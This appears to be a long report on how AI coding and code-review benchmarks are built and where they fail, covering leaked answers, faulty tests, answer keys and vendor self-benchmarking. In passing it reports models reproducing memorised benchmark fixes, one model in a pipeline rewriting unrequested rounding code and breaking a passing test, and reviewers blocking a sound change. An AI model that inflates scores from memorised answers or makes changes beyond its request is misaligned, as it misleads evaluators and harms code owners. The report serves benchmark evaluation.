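Other new benchmarks test more than whether code works. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* checks patches against project practices that aren't in the instructions. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, for work such as billing and tax calculations. Fable 5.1 had the best result, 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, too few to rank models with similar scores, but it suggests that a model with a high public score can still have trouble with a company's own code.

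### What developers ask for

Even the strictest of these tests require a patch. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examines 4,782 sessions between software engineers and coding agents to find out what developers want from agents. The researchers work at JetBrains, which sells programming tools, and the sessions came from engineers using those tools in their everyday work.

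Bug fixes and new features make up 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. When an AI model sorted about 14,000 user messages into 16 types, those two made up about 45% (25.9% bug fixes and 18.9% new features). The rest asked agents to explain or reorganise code, plan or review changes, and run commands, among other things. In sessions with at least three messages, 6.1% of messages asked how the project's own code worked and another 9.7% were general programming questions.

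People also moved between these types of work within a session. Someone might start by requesting a feature, then ask how the existing code behaves, work out a plan and request a review. Slinko and colleagues chart these switches but don't give a single rate for them.

About half of the sessions (50.9%) had only one message, so developers often use an agent for a single request and answer. But that message rarely looks like a benchmark task. The first message in a session averaged 31 words, while Snorkel AI shows a SWE-Bench Pro task with 6,008 characters of instructions, or around a thousand words. Developers leave much for the agent to work out, and a benchmark with such detailed instructions hardly tests that ability.

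The classification is only approximate. When three AI models labelled the same 100 sessions, any two of them agreed on about 76% of the labels, and Slinko and colleagues had no human labels to check them against. The mix of work also depends on the product. In three public collections of sessions, it differed from the JetBrains mix and from one collection to another. Running commands dominated one collection, and planning had a larger share in another. No single benchmark could match them all, and a team that mostly reviews code would need yet another mix.

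### Rebuilding a benchmark around real sessions

Slinko and colleagues also built SWE-TaskFlow to make an existing benchmark more like the sessions they had observed. It keeps each task's code, required change and tests, but uses an AI model to split the long description into three messages. The agent can act on each message before it sees the next. It might get the main request first and an important constraint later, as it would from a colleague who hadn't thought everything through.

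Some tasks also include up to three questions about how the project's code works. Each question has a hidden reference answer, and a short program must find evidence for that answer in the code before the question is added to the task. A model judge compares the agent's reply with the reference answer.

To see how well the new tasks match real sessions, the researchers compare three distributions: the number of messages in a session, the types of request, and the moves from one type to the next. Let P be one of these distributions in real sessions, Q the same distribution in the benchmark, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart P and Q are:

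JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose half of the real messages ask for edits and half ask questions, but the benchmark asks only for edits. M is then 75% edits and 25% questions, and the divergence comes to 0.31. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity of 0.69. The overall alignment score combines the three similarities:

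Alignment = 100 × (S_length × S_type × S_transition)^(1/3)

Because the measures are multiplied together, a benchmark with a complete mismatch on one scores zero, however well it does on the others. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks score zero against the longer JetBrains sessions because the tasks have one message and those sessions have at least three. Splitting the task descriptions raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions raises it to 77.8.

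Splitting the work into steps made the test more realistic and roughly doubled the cost, but it did not consistently change the share of tasks solved. The differences varied from model to model and were mostly about as large as those between repeated runs of the same test. The comparison used 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with four models and three runs of each.

This is a point in favour of ordinary benchmarks. A buyer could have used the one-message score to estimate fairly accurately how many tasks these models would solve when the requirements arrived in stages. The doubled cost matters to whoever pays it and is a reason to report cost next to the score, but it doesn't make the score wrong.

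Still, the study tested a fairly narrow kind of realism. The later messages were fixed in advance, so no simulated user ever complained about a bad edit or changed course in response to one. The researchers ran no significance tests and treat the differences as indicating only a direction. They also cite earlier work on short programming exercises, where revealing a problem gradually did change the scores. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tests a harsher interruption, in which an agent must return to a task after working on four other unfinished ones from the same project, but it too scores only the final patch.

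More importantly, SWE-TaskFlow doesn't include code review. Slinko and colleagues could add questions about code because they could check the answers, and the models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of them correctly. They consider checking a plan or a review automatically to be an open problem. We therefore can't tell from their experiment whether the model that solves the most tasks would also write the best reviews.

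### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Some benchmarks also have flawed tests for the part of the job they do cover. In its audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI found that 35.5% had tests that required particular details of the code, and another 18.8% had tests for behaviour the description didn't mention. In one SymPy task, the description covers only a single answer missing from the output of a function called nthroot_mod. The tests also cover two other problems that the original pull request fixed, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

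OpenAI also looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini recalled the new rule for checking usernames in Django and the line numbers of the change. These examples show that the models had seen some answers, but not how much this raised each model's score, so a small lead is hard to trust.

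The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to drop a test where leaks could inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI found the same problem in its own model, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests it published.

These faults affect METR's study too. If faulty tests reject good patches, maintainers would have accepted some of the work that METR counted as refused, and the true gap is smaller than 24 points. METR found only one such issue in 27, but with a sample that small the rate could be as high as 19%, which would shrink the gap to about 12 points. Leaks would instead make the measured gap too small, because a model that remembers the human fix will probably write something a maintainer likes.

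When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety also adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes developers making the same switch. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A review by AI agents with human supervision had found 200 broken tasks, and another by software engineers had found 249.

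Only about 70% of the benchmark's tasks are sound, so at least 10 or so percentage points of the best model's 80.3% score must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement the task didn't state. SWE-TaskFlow uses the same tasks, so these faults may also have made any effect of splitting the work into steps harder to detect.

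No single benchmark seems to have become the standard. Artificial Analysis uses FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench in its coding index, and Cognition compares its own results with Terminal-Bench and another benchmark, DeepSWE. Developers' own announcements are hard to compare because, as Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, developers often publish scores with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools. He notes that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding by the numbers published that September, with Fable 5.1 far behind, but he doesn't take this ranking at face value.

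Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish the results of its audits, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. That would help buyers a good deal, but it is hard to do while keeping the tasks secret, which is the most obvious protection against leaks. Cognition does not plan to release FrontierCode's tasks, so models are less likely to have memorised the answers, but outsiders can't audit the tests as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

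## How is skill at code review tested, and how sound are the tests?

A code review is a list of comments, so an evaluator can't test it by running it, as they could a patch. They must first list the issues a review should catch, and scores depend heavily on what that list includes. One AI reviewer caught 82% of the bugs in its maker's test, but only 45% of the issues when a competitor tested it on the same five projects with a longer list.

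### Five ways to write the key

The simplest answer key is the set of comments that human reviewers left. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected about 3,000 merged pull requests from GitHub and kept 350, each with at least two substantive human comments and no more than 30% of its comments written by AI tools. A key like this records what mattered to people who knew the project, which can include points about design. But it is an incomplete and rather noisy list of what was wrong, because reviewers overlook problems and also ask questions and state preferences. Their comments also mostly concern problems that are easy to locate. Kumar classed 66% of the pull requests as having issues visible in the changed lines, and only 12% as having issues that involve other files.

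Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, had a model insert the problems instead. It took 100 merged pull requests, worked out each project's coding rules, and added 580 bugs and rule violations. The method also works on private code, which models are less likely to have seen in training, and it can produce as many tasks as the evaluator wants. However, a model's bugs may not resemble the ones people write. Dev Interrupted's *What we learned running the industry’s first AI code review benchmark* reports that Claude sometimes left obvious hints in the bugs it wrote, so the team had to pick the most human-looking version or edit out the hints by hand. The answer key also omits any real defects already in the pull requests. In another post, Qodo itself calls pull requests from ordinary development the most valuable data.

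Greptile (2025), which also sells an AI reviewer, used real bugs written by people. It found ten bug fixes in each of five open-source projects and traced each bug back to the commit that introduced it, which is where the reviewer being tested has to catch it. Every bug in the answer key mattered enough for someone to fix it later, which may not be true of bugs written by a model. But the key has only one bug per pull request, and it can't include problems that nobody has fixed yet.

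The fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. In *Your AI code reviewer may have already seen the answers*, Harloff (2026), the technical head of the security company Dam Secure, makes this complaint about security tests, many of which use well-known practice applications with deliberate flaws. In a private test, recall on unseen bugs was as low as 32.5%. The private bugs may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that the public scores came from memory.

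In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned human review comments into executable tests. They started with 1,313 comments and used a model to remove those that no test could settle, which left 595. For each of these, GPT-5.2 tried to write a test that failed on the code the reviewer saw and passed once the code's author had dealt with the comment. It succeeded for 481. A coding agent then tried to fix the code using each human comment, and the researchers kept only the 234 tests that its fixes passed. The resulting benchmark, c-CRAB, has 184 pull requests. One of the researchers works at SonarSource, which sells code analysis tools.

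The researchers score an AI reviewer on c-CRAB by having the same coding agent revise the code according to the reviewer's comments, then running the tests. This method avoids having to decide whether two comments mean the same thing, but it left fewer than one in five of the original comments in the benchmark. Human reviewers score 100% on c-CRAB only because the researchers discarded every comment that the coding agent couldn't act on, so their score doesn't measure human skill.

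The last method is to pool findings from several sources and check them. *AACR-Bench* combines human comments with issues suggested by models, all checked by experts, for 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), from GitHub, which sells the Copilot reviewer, covers 219 pull requests and describes its pooled answer key as "multi-source ground truth." Pooling finds many problems that any single reviewer would miss. Entelligence's *The 2026 AI Code Review Benchmark* started with comments from models alone: Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Entelligence kept the issues that most of the models raised, and its staff then checked them. This process would exclude a subtle bug that only one model noticed.

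These methods produce keys of very different lengths. The table includes the offline test from Martian, an AI company, which Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* lists as having 50 pull requests and 173 "golden comments," a common name for the entries in an answer key. (Martian also has an online track, which follows how developers respond to review bots.)

| Benchmark | Source of the answers | Pull requests | Issues per pull request |
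|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | Later bug fixes | 50 | 1.0 |
| c-CRAB | Human comments turned into tests | 184 | 1.3 |
| Martian, offline | Issues verified by people | 50 | 3.5 |
| Qodo | Bugs inserted by a model | 100 | 5.8 |
| AACR-Bench | People and models, pooled | 200 | 10.7 |

The pull requests also differ, but probably not by a factor of ten. A reviewer who finds two real problems in every pull request could score 100% on Greptile's test and less than 20% on AACR-Bench.

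### Deciding whether a comment matches

Older benchmarks compare the wording of a model's comment with that of a reference comment, which works badly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a human reviewer of a Telegram library warned that the call check_keyboard_type([1]) would raise an exception. Codex warned that malformed inputs such as [1] could raise errors when the function should return False. Both comments describe the same problem, but they scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which measures shared runs of up to four words. Comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, gave only 55.

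Other benchmarks check whether a comment points to the right lines, but then even a wrong complaint about those lines gets credit. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), from which c-CRAB took its pull requests, combines checks of location and wording with a model judge's assessment.

SWE-PRBench relies mostly on a model judge, GPT-5.2, which labels each of the tested model's comments as confirmed, plausible or fabricated. A confirmed comment raises the same issue as a human comment, in the same area of the code, and calls for the same type of change. A plausible comment is correct but matches no human comment. A fabricated comment is false or refers to code that the tested model wasn't shown. Comments are paired one to one with human comments, so a model that makes the same point three times gets credit once.

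Kumar tested the judge by labelling 30 comments, ten from each category, without seeing its verdicts. The labels agreed in 83.3% of cases, or 25 of the 30. With three equal categories, guessing would produce agreement about a third of the time, and Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (0.833 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.75

A kappa of 0.75 is fairly good, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But with only 30 comments, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 127 comments that GPT-5.2 had also judged, the two agreed on 78.7% of them, for a kappa of 0.616, so about one label in five depended on which model was the judge. But the judges ranked three ways of prompting the reviewer in the same order, so comparisons may be more reliable than the scores.

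Model judges can also be too generous. On a change to the analytics product PostHog, a human reviewer objected to a field limited to 200 characters and asked for a TextField, which has no such limit. Claude Code also noticed the limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. A model judge counted this as a match with the reviewer's comment. c-CRAB did not, because its test checks the source code for TextField.

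Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage of tests, and their argument is reasonable here because a higher limit only postpones the problem. However, 192 of their 234 tests inspect the text of the code without running it, and a test that requires one particular solution may reject others that work. SWE-bench Verified had the same fault when its tests required a function called get_annotation. Two of the researchers checked 50 c-CRAB tasks and reported 84% agreement. Some of the remaining tests covered only part of the human comment or were too specific to one way of fixing the code.

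*CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 model judges on coding tasks other than code review and found that all of them changed their verdicts with the order of the answers, the names of variables and misleading comments in the code. A review judge has to read the same kind of material, so it may be unstable too. DoorDash, which built a review benchmark for its own engineers, sensibly has staff inspect cases where the judge, human feedback and behaviour in production disagree. They decide whether the finding is real and recalibrate the judge accordingly.

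### When a correct comment counts as a mistake

Even a perfect judge can only compare comments with the key. The key for the discount-code pull request listed four issues. Suppose Model E posts six comments, and three match issues in the key. Two more correctly point out that a large discount can make the total negative and that codes typed in capitals don't work, but neither issue is in the key. The sixth is wrong.

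Model E's measured precision is 50% (3 of 6), its recall is 75% (3 of 4) and its F1 is 60%. Adding the two real issues to the key would raise all three measures to 83%, because the model would then have found 5 of 6 issues with 6 comments.

Model F posts only three comments, and all of them match the original key. Correcting the key lowers its score:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
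| Model E, original key | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Model F, original key | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| Model E, corrected key | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Model F, corrected key | 100% | 50% | 67% |

Model F scores 26 points higher than the other model with the first key and 16 points lower with the second, although neither model's review has changed. An incomplete key favours a reviewer who says little and sticks to what people usually mention.

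Correct comments that aren't in the answer key seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues read 92 comments that four AI reviewers made on six pull requests, and judged 77 (84%) useful. At c-CRAB's average of 1.3 issues per pull request, an answer key for six would list about eight issues. Even if all four reviewers found every one, that would account for only about 32 of the 77 useful comments. Zhang and colleagues used a fairly lenient standard, though. They counted any valid suggestion for improving the code as useful, and a busy author might not want all of them.

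Benchmarks score these extra comments differently. c-CRAB ignores them and reports only how many of the human reviewers' concerns the tool caught, so posting dozens of comments doesn't lower a tool's score. SWE-PRBench doesn't count plausible extra comments as fabricated, but they do lower the efficiency component, which is a small part of the score. Two benchmarks could therefore rate a tool that posts many comments differently, even if they used the same pull requests and answer key.

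### How Greptile's 82% became 45%

In the benchmark Greptile published in July 2025, its own tool came first with a catch rate of 82%, 24 points ahead of the next. By Greptile's own figures, the tool tied with Cursor's Bugbot at 58% on critical bugs, so its lead came from less serious ones. Qodo points out that false positives don't affect the catch rate, so the result doesn't measure how many useless comments a developer would have to read.

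In December 2025 Augment Code, which sells a competing code review tool, published results for seven tools on 50 pull requests from the same five projects. Utture (2025) explains in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects* that many pull requests had real issues missing from the original key. Augment's staff went through each pull request by hand, added issues, changed some severity ratings and checked the results against the tools' output. With the revised key, Greptile's recall and precision were both 45%, and Augment's own tool came first.

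Tenki (2026), another seller of a review tool, ran a third version in May 2026. It used Greptile's 50 pull requests but wrote its own answer key of 122 bugs, and its own tool ranked first.

| Who ran the test | Issues in the key | Greptile's recall | Greptile's precision | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | 50 | 82% | Not part of the score | Greptile, 82% |
| Augment | More than 50 | 45% | 45% | Augment, 55% |
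| Tenki | 122 | 36% | 16% | Tenki, 69% |

Chance doesn't explain a fall this large. With 50 bugs, a result of 82% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 69% to 90%. The longer keys probably explain much of it. Greptile's 82% is 41 bugs out of 50, and in Tenki's test it caught 44 out of 122. The number of bugs it caught barely changed, while the number it was supposed to catch more than doubled. (The 44 need not include the original 41, and the tool may have changed in the ten months between the tests.)

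So the 82% and the 45% can both be accurate. The first is the share caught of bugs that someone later fixed, and the second is the share caught of everything that Augment's staff considered a real issue. A buyer who mainly wants to prevent serious failures may care more about the first measure, although 50 bugs are too few to estimate it well. The precision figures are harder to reconcile. Greptile's was almost three times as high in Augment's test as in Tenki's, which could reflect differences in the answer keys, the judges or the versions of the tool.

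In *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, Jai (2026) surveyed the field in February 2026 and found that every vendor with a published benchmark had come first on it. Jai writes for DeepSource, which sells a review tool and has its own benchmark, as Jai acknowledges in the post. Propel came first using Augment's answer key, which it could present as the work of an outsider. This can all happen without cheating, because people who build a review tool have firm ideas about what a good review contains and tend to write an answer key that agrees with them. Vendors also have little reason to publish a benchmark on which their tool did not come first.

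Jai recommends hiding the tools' names from the judge, publishing every verdict, and distrusting any test with fewer than 100 tasks. DeepSource does the first two. These are good rules, but a vendor can still influence which tasks go into the test. Jai also notes that Qodo had published its pull requests and the tools' reviews but not the list of inserted bugs, so nobody else could reproduce its scores.

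### Who supplied the answers in ReviewBench?

A pooled key is also a problem because it may later be used to test the tools that supplied its answers. GitHub runs ReviewBench, and its Copilot reportedly supplied 1,185 (45%) of the 2,623 true findings in the benchmark's key. Human reviewers reportedly supplied only 39 (1.5%).

Those findings may all be real problems, but they are the kind that Copilot finds. Suppose an answer key has 100 issues, of which 45 came from Tool X and 55 from people. When Tool X is tested, it finds 27 of its own issues again and 11 of the others, for a recall of 38%. A rival finds 9 of Tool X's issues and 22 of the others, for a recall of 31%. Tool X has the higher recall overall, but on the 55 issues that came from people, the rival's recall is 40% and Tool X's is 20%.

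Evaluators can check for this by rescoring each tool without the issues that only that tool supplied. If the ranking stays the same, where the answers came from matters much less.

A version of Copilot's reviewer did rank first among 28 entries soon after ReviewBench's release, when Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on software, queried the leaderboard on 11 October. It had found 26% of the confirmed issues (its recall), with a precision of 87.8%. That recall is some evidence that Copilot wasn't simply repeating its own answers, since repeating all of them would have given it about 45%. But a smaller advantage than that over its rivals would be enough to affect the ranking.

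*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GitHub also used ReviewBench, along with live experiments, to develop Copilot's three review tiers. That is a reasonable use of a benchmark, but the more GitHub tunes Copilot on these 219 pull requests, the less reliably a high score on them indicates how well it reviews other code. In GitHub's tests, a combination of two models caught 66.2% of ReviewBench's critical bugs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 26%, because the set-up was different and it covers only the most serious issues.

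LangChain, which sells tools for building AI agents, has a separate benchmark also called ReviewBench, and scores on the two can't be compared. LangChain found raw human comments too noisy, so it filtered them, first with a model and then by hand. The reviewer can look through the whole codebase, and a model judge scores precision and coverage (recall).

### What an answer key leaves out

Design judgements are hard to put in an answer key because good engineers disagree about them. Jai observes that security flaws usually have entries in a public database, but nobody keeps a database of acceptable code. Cate (2026), who has managed engineering teams, calls review "subjective work presented with the illusion of objectivity" in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*.

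Making answer keys more objective tends to remove points about design and local custom. Greptile's key contains only bugs, and Zhang and colleagues dropped comments that a test couldn't verify. Some of these points do remain in c-CRAB's source material. On one project, a reviewer asked the author to use os.getenv('COLAB_GPU') instead of IS_COLAB, for consistency with the existing code. Either would presumably have worked, and a reviewer would need to know the project to raise the issue. AI reviewers commented on design, documentation and maintainability much less often than people did, so a benchmark that omits these topics will make AI reviewers look closer to human reviewers than they are.

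SWE-PRBench restricts the reviewer in another way, by giving each model a fixed prompt of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and not letting it open other files. The reviewer of the discount-code change found the tax error by opening a function outside the diff, which a model in this test couldn't do.

An answer key also leaves out what the team learns from code review. Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. If an AI reviewer finds every listed defect, it will get a perfect score, but if people stop reading the code, the team may understand its system less well a year later.

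Review comments can also lead to harm. Imbue (2026) had one model write code, another review it and a third make the requested fixes. In one case the reviewer asked for more tests. The third model added them, but it also rewrote some rounding calculations and broke a test that had passed. The third model was mostly at fault, but every change a reviewer requests on a real pull request carries the same risk. c-CRAB's score wouldn't reflect this damage, because it depends only on the tests made from human comments.

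Most of these tests also do little to measure whether a reviewer stays silent when a change needs no comment. Every pull request in Greptile's set contains a bug, and every one in SWE-PRBench has at least two substantive comments from people. Kumar asks each model for four to six issues per pull request. In ordinary use, many changes need no comment. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot posts nothing in 29% of its reviews, on the principle that "silence is better than noise."

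Recall can't measure whether a reviewer leaves sound code alone, because a pull request with no issues has an empty answer key and its recall is zero divided by zero. An evaluator would have to add sound pull requests to the test and report separately how often the reviewer leaves them alone. Even then, silence is only good if the reviewer has checked the code properly. Pogorelec describes one of Copilot's reviewers warning that an app could crash if a product was missing. Another reviewer opened a separate file, saw that the app already handled missing products, and so had a reason to drop the warning. Copilot's cheapest tier relies on a vote among four reviewers, so it can also drop a real bug that only one of them noticed.

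## Are the models that write code best also the best reviewers?

Strong coding models are often good reviewers, but not reliably enough for a team to choose a reviewer by its coding score. In several tests, a smaller, cheaper model found more problems than a larger one from the same company, often because it commented more readily. Changing the prompt, effort setting or harness can also affect results more than changing the model.

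### When the smaller model finds more

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models' reviews of the same 150 code changes. In 100 of the changes, software had inserted a known bug into a short piece of code. The other 50 were real pull requests that fixed bugs in eight open-source projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger Anthropic model that cost about three times as much per review. Haiku's lead over Sonnet was wider when the researchers ran both on Martian's offline test.

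| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 changes: F1 | 36.5% | 34.3% |
| 150 changes: recall | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| 150 changes: precision | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| 150 changes: F1 weighted by severity | 48.5% | 54.3% |
| Martian: F1 | 36.4% | 27.1% |
| Martian: recall | 41.2% | 22.1% |
| Martian: precision | 32.6% | 35.3% |

Haiku found more issues than Sonnet partly because it commented more. On Martian's test, Haiku posted 172 comments, 56 of which matched one of the 136 issues then in the answer key. Sonnet posted 85, of which 30 matched. Sonnet's comments were more likely to be right on both tests.

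Sonnet also led on the 150 changes when F1 was weighted by severity, with a critical bug counting four times as much as a medium one and eight times as much as a minor one. A team that mainly wants to prevent serious failures could therefore choose Sonnet, while another team would choose Haiku based on the same evidence.

Haiku's lead on the 150 changes could easily be luck, since it had just 12 more correct findings out of roughly 340 issues. The gap on Martian's test is much less likely to be luck.

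DoorDash, which uses AI reviewers but doesn't sell them, saw something similar. In its two-stage system, a scout model picks out suspicious parts of a change and a second model investigates them. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the scout, Sonnet 5 as the second model found 321 real problems in 105 pull requests, while the larger Opus 4.8 found 226. Sonnet 5 posted about 50% more comments than Opus, and its precision, weighted by severity, was slightly lower (77% against 81%).

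However, larger models don't always make fewer comments. With Kimi K2.6 as the scout, Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic's most expensive line, found 537 real problems, while Opus 4.8 found 396. Fable was also more precise. Some models comment little whatever their size. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a test of reviews that run over several rounds, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 commented so cautiously that their recall was consistently low.

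### Did the models collapse on real code?

Haiku's F1 was 84.7% on the inserted bugs but only 6.6% on the 50 real pull requests. Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests with inserted bugs greatly exaggerate what models can do. Some drop was likely, because the median real change was 117 lines long and the median change with an inserted bug was five. But the same model scored 36.4% on Martian's real pull requests, so although real code was probably harder, much of the drop may come from the answer key.

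Software generated the answer key for the 50 real pull requests by marking each block of lines that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. A single bug fixed in five places could therefore count as five issues, and the researchers acknowledge that some blocks may have been refactoring. The pull requests were also the fixes themselves, and the researchers' description of the data doesn't mention reversing them. If they weren't reversed, the models were looking for bugs in code that someone had just repaired.

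One of the results is impossible as described. The researchers pooled Haiku's and Sonnet's comments, keeping every finding from either model, and reported a recall of 22.6% for the pool, although Haiku's recall alone was 29.3%. Adding Sonnet's comments could lower precision but not recall, because every issue that Haiku found is still in the pool. The researchers may have matched comments to the key more strictly in some tables than in others, since Haiku has 61 correct findings in their breakdown by language and 92 in their main comparison. Whatever the cause, these figures don't support their conclusion that combining models makes reviews worse.

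One of the three authors works for VibeOps, which sells an AI review tool, and all the models used the company's prompt. A vendor saves money if a cheap model reviews as well as an expensive one, so independent confirmation would be useful. Martian's test provides some, since outsiders wrote its answer key, but the same researchers ran it.

### Scores against human reviewers' comments

Combining reviewers did help on c-CRAB, the benchmark that turns human review comments into tests. Zhang and colleagues found that fixes based on Claude Code's reviews passed 32.1% of the tests, compared with 24.8% for Devin, 23.1% for PR-Agent and 20.1% for Codex. For 41.5% of the tests, a review from at least one of the four led to a passing fix.

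Claude Code's lead over Codex and PR-Agent came entirely from tests that only inspect the code's text. On the 42 tests that run the code, all three passed 38.1%. A team that cares mostly about how the program behaves might reasonably prefer Codex, which did equally well on those tests while posting an average of 1.8 comments per pull request, compared with Claude Code's 7.3.

SWE-PRBench compares models directly on 100 pull requests. A model's overall score rises when it finds the issues that human reviewers raised and falls when it makes things up. Each model reviewed every pull request with three prompts: one with the diff and a summary of the change, one that added context from the surrounding code, and one that also added an outline of the tests.

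| Model | Score, diff only | Score, with surrounding code | Score, with tests too | Human issues found (diff only) | Fabricated comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 31% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 31% | 32% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 22% | 19% |
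| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 21% | 35% |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 26% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 22% | 42% |

Haiku and Sonnet almost tie. Haiku leads by 0.153 to 0.152 on Kumar's combined score, but Sonnet would lead by 0.149 to 0.142 on a plain average of the three columns. The top four models are statistically indistinguishable. As in the other comparison, Haiku found slightly more problems, while Sonnet was more trustworthy, with about a third fewer fabrications.

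All eight models scored lower with the fullest prompt than with the diff alone. Both Mistral models recovered slightly when the prompt included tests, although Kumar describes a steady decline. Extra context lowered scores most on issues that depend on the surrounding code, where it should have helped. Sonnet's score on these issues fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when the prompt included some of that code.

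Kumar suggests that models struggle to focus on the changed lines when a prompt mixes them with unchanged ones. Length alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the prompt with the most context was only about 500 tokens longer than the shortest. This doesn't mean that teams should hide the codebase from an AI reviewer, because these models received context that someone else had selected, whereas a reviewer with tools can open only the file it needs.

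### Newer models and their verdicts

Several of those models are now very old. CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (September 2026) reports that Astra caught about 4% more labelled bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol and 22% more than Claude Opus 5. These are relative gains, so 4% more would mean 52 bugs where Sol caught 50. On harder reviews that involved several files, the gains were 20% over Sol and 33% over Opus. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, calls the result early and directional. The comparison counts the bugs each model catches but not the comments that waste the author's time.

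When CodeRabbit compared Opus 5 at very high effort with its own production reviewer, Opus was more precise on the comments that called for action (39.3% against 35.2%). But it caught fewer of the known issues (55.2% against 61.1%) and posted four times as many nitpicks (92 against 23).

Darling (2026), in *Which AI Model Reviews SQL Server Code Best?*, included a test of restraint. Darling, who sells database training, planted five problems in one pull request and left another with nothing wrong. Each model reviewed both five times, with no tools and no memory of its earlier reviews. A model could hold a pull request back or let it through. These are the six models that gave verdicts, with OpenAI's at medium effort:

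| Model | Named all five problems | Held back the faulty change | Held back the sound change | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
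| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

Darling ranks Claude first because only Opus and Sonnet named every problem in every run. Across 25 runs, the four OpenAI models never mentioned either of two faults in the script that changes the database. One was that the script would fail if run a second time. Raising Sol's effort setting made no difference.

But the last column, which adds up Darling's results, nearly reverses the order. The two Claude models held back the sound change in nine of ten runs, while Astra's verdict was right every time. On this evidence, Claude is the better choice if a person reads the comments and decides, and Astra is better if the verdict automatically blocks a change.

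Five runs on the same pull request are very little evidence, though. They show how consistent a model is on that pull request, but may not indicate how well it reviews others. Small changes to the prompt can also remove a difference between models. Three of the changes in the faulty pull request combined to cause an error that Darling hadn't planned. Opus explained it in all five runs and Sonnet in only one, but Sonnet found it every time after Darling added a line to its instructions.

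Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested verdicts on a larger set of changes by asking three Claude models to accept or reject 90 patches to Django. Every patch had passed its SWE-bench Verified tests, but stricter tests and a further check showed that 55 were wrong. Shen and colleagues build a harness that uses AI reviewers in this way.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
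|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
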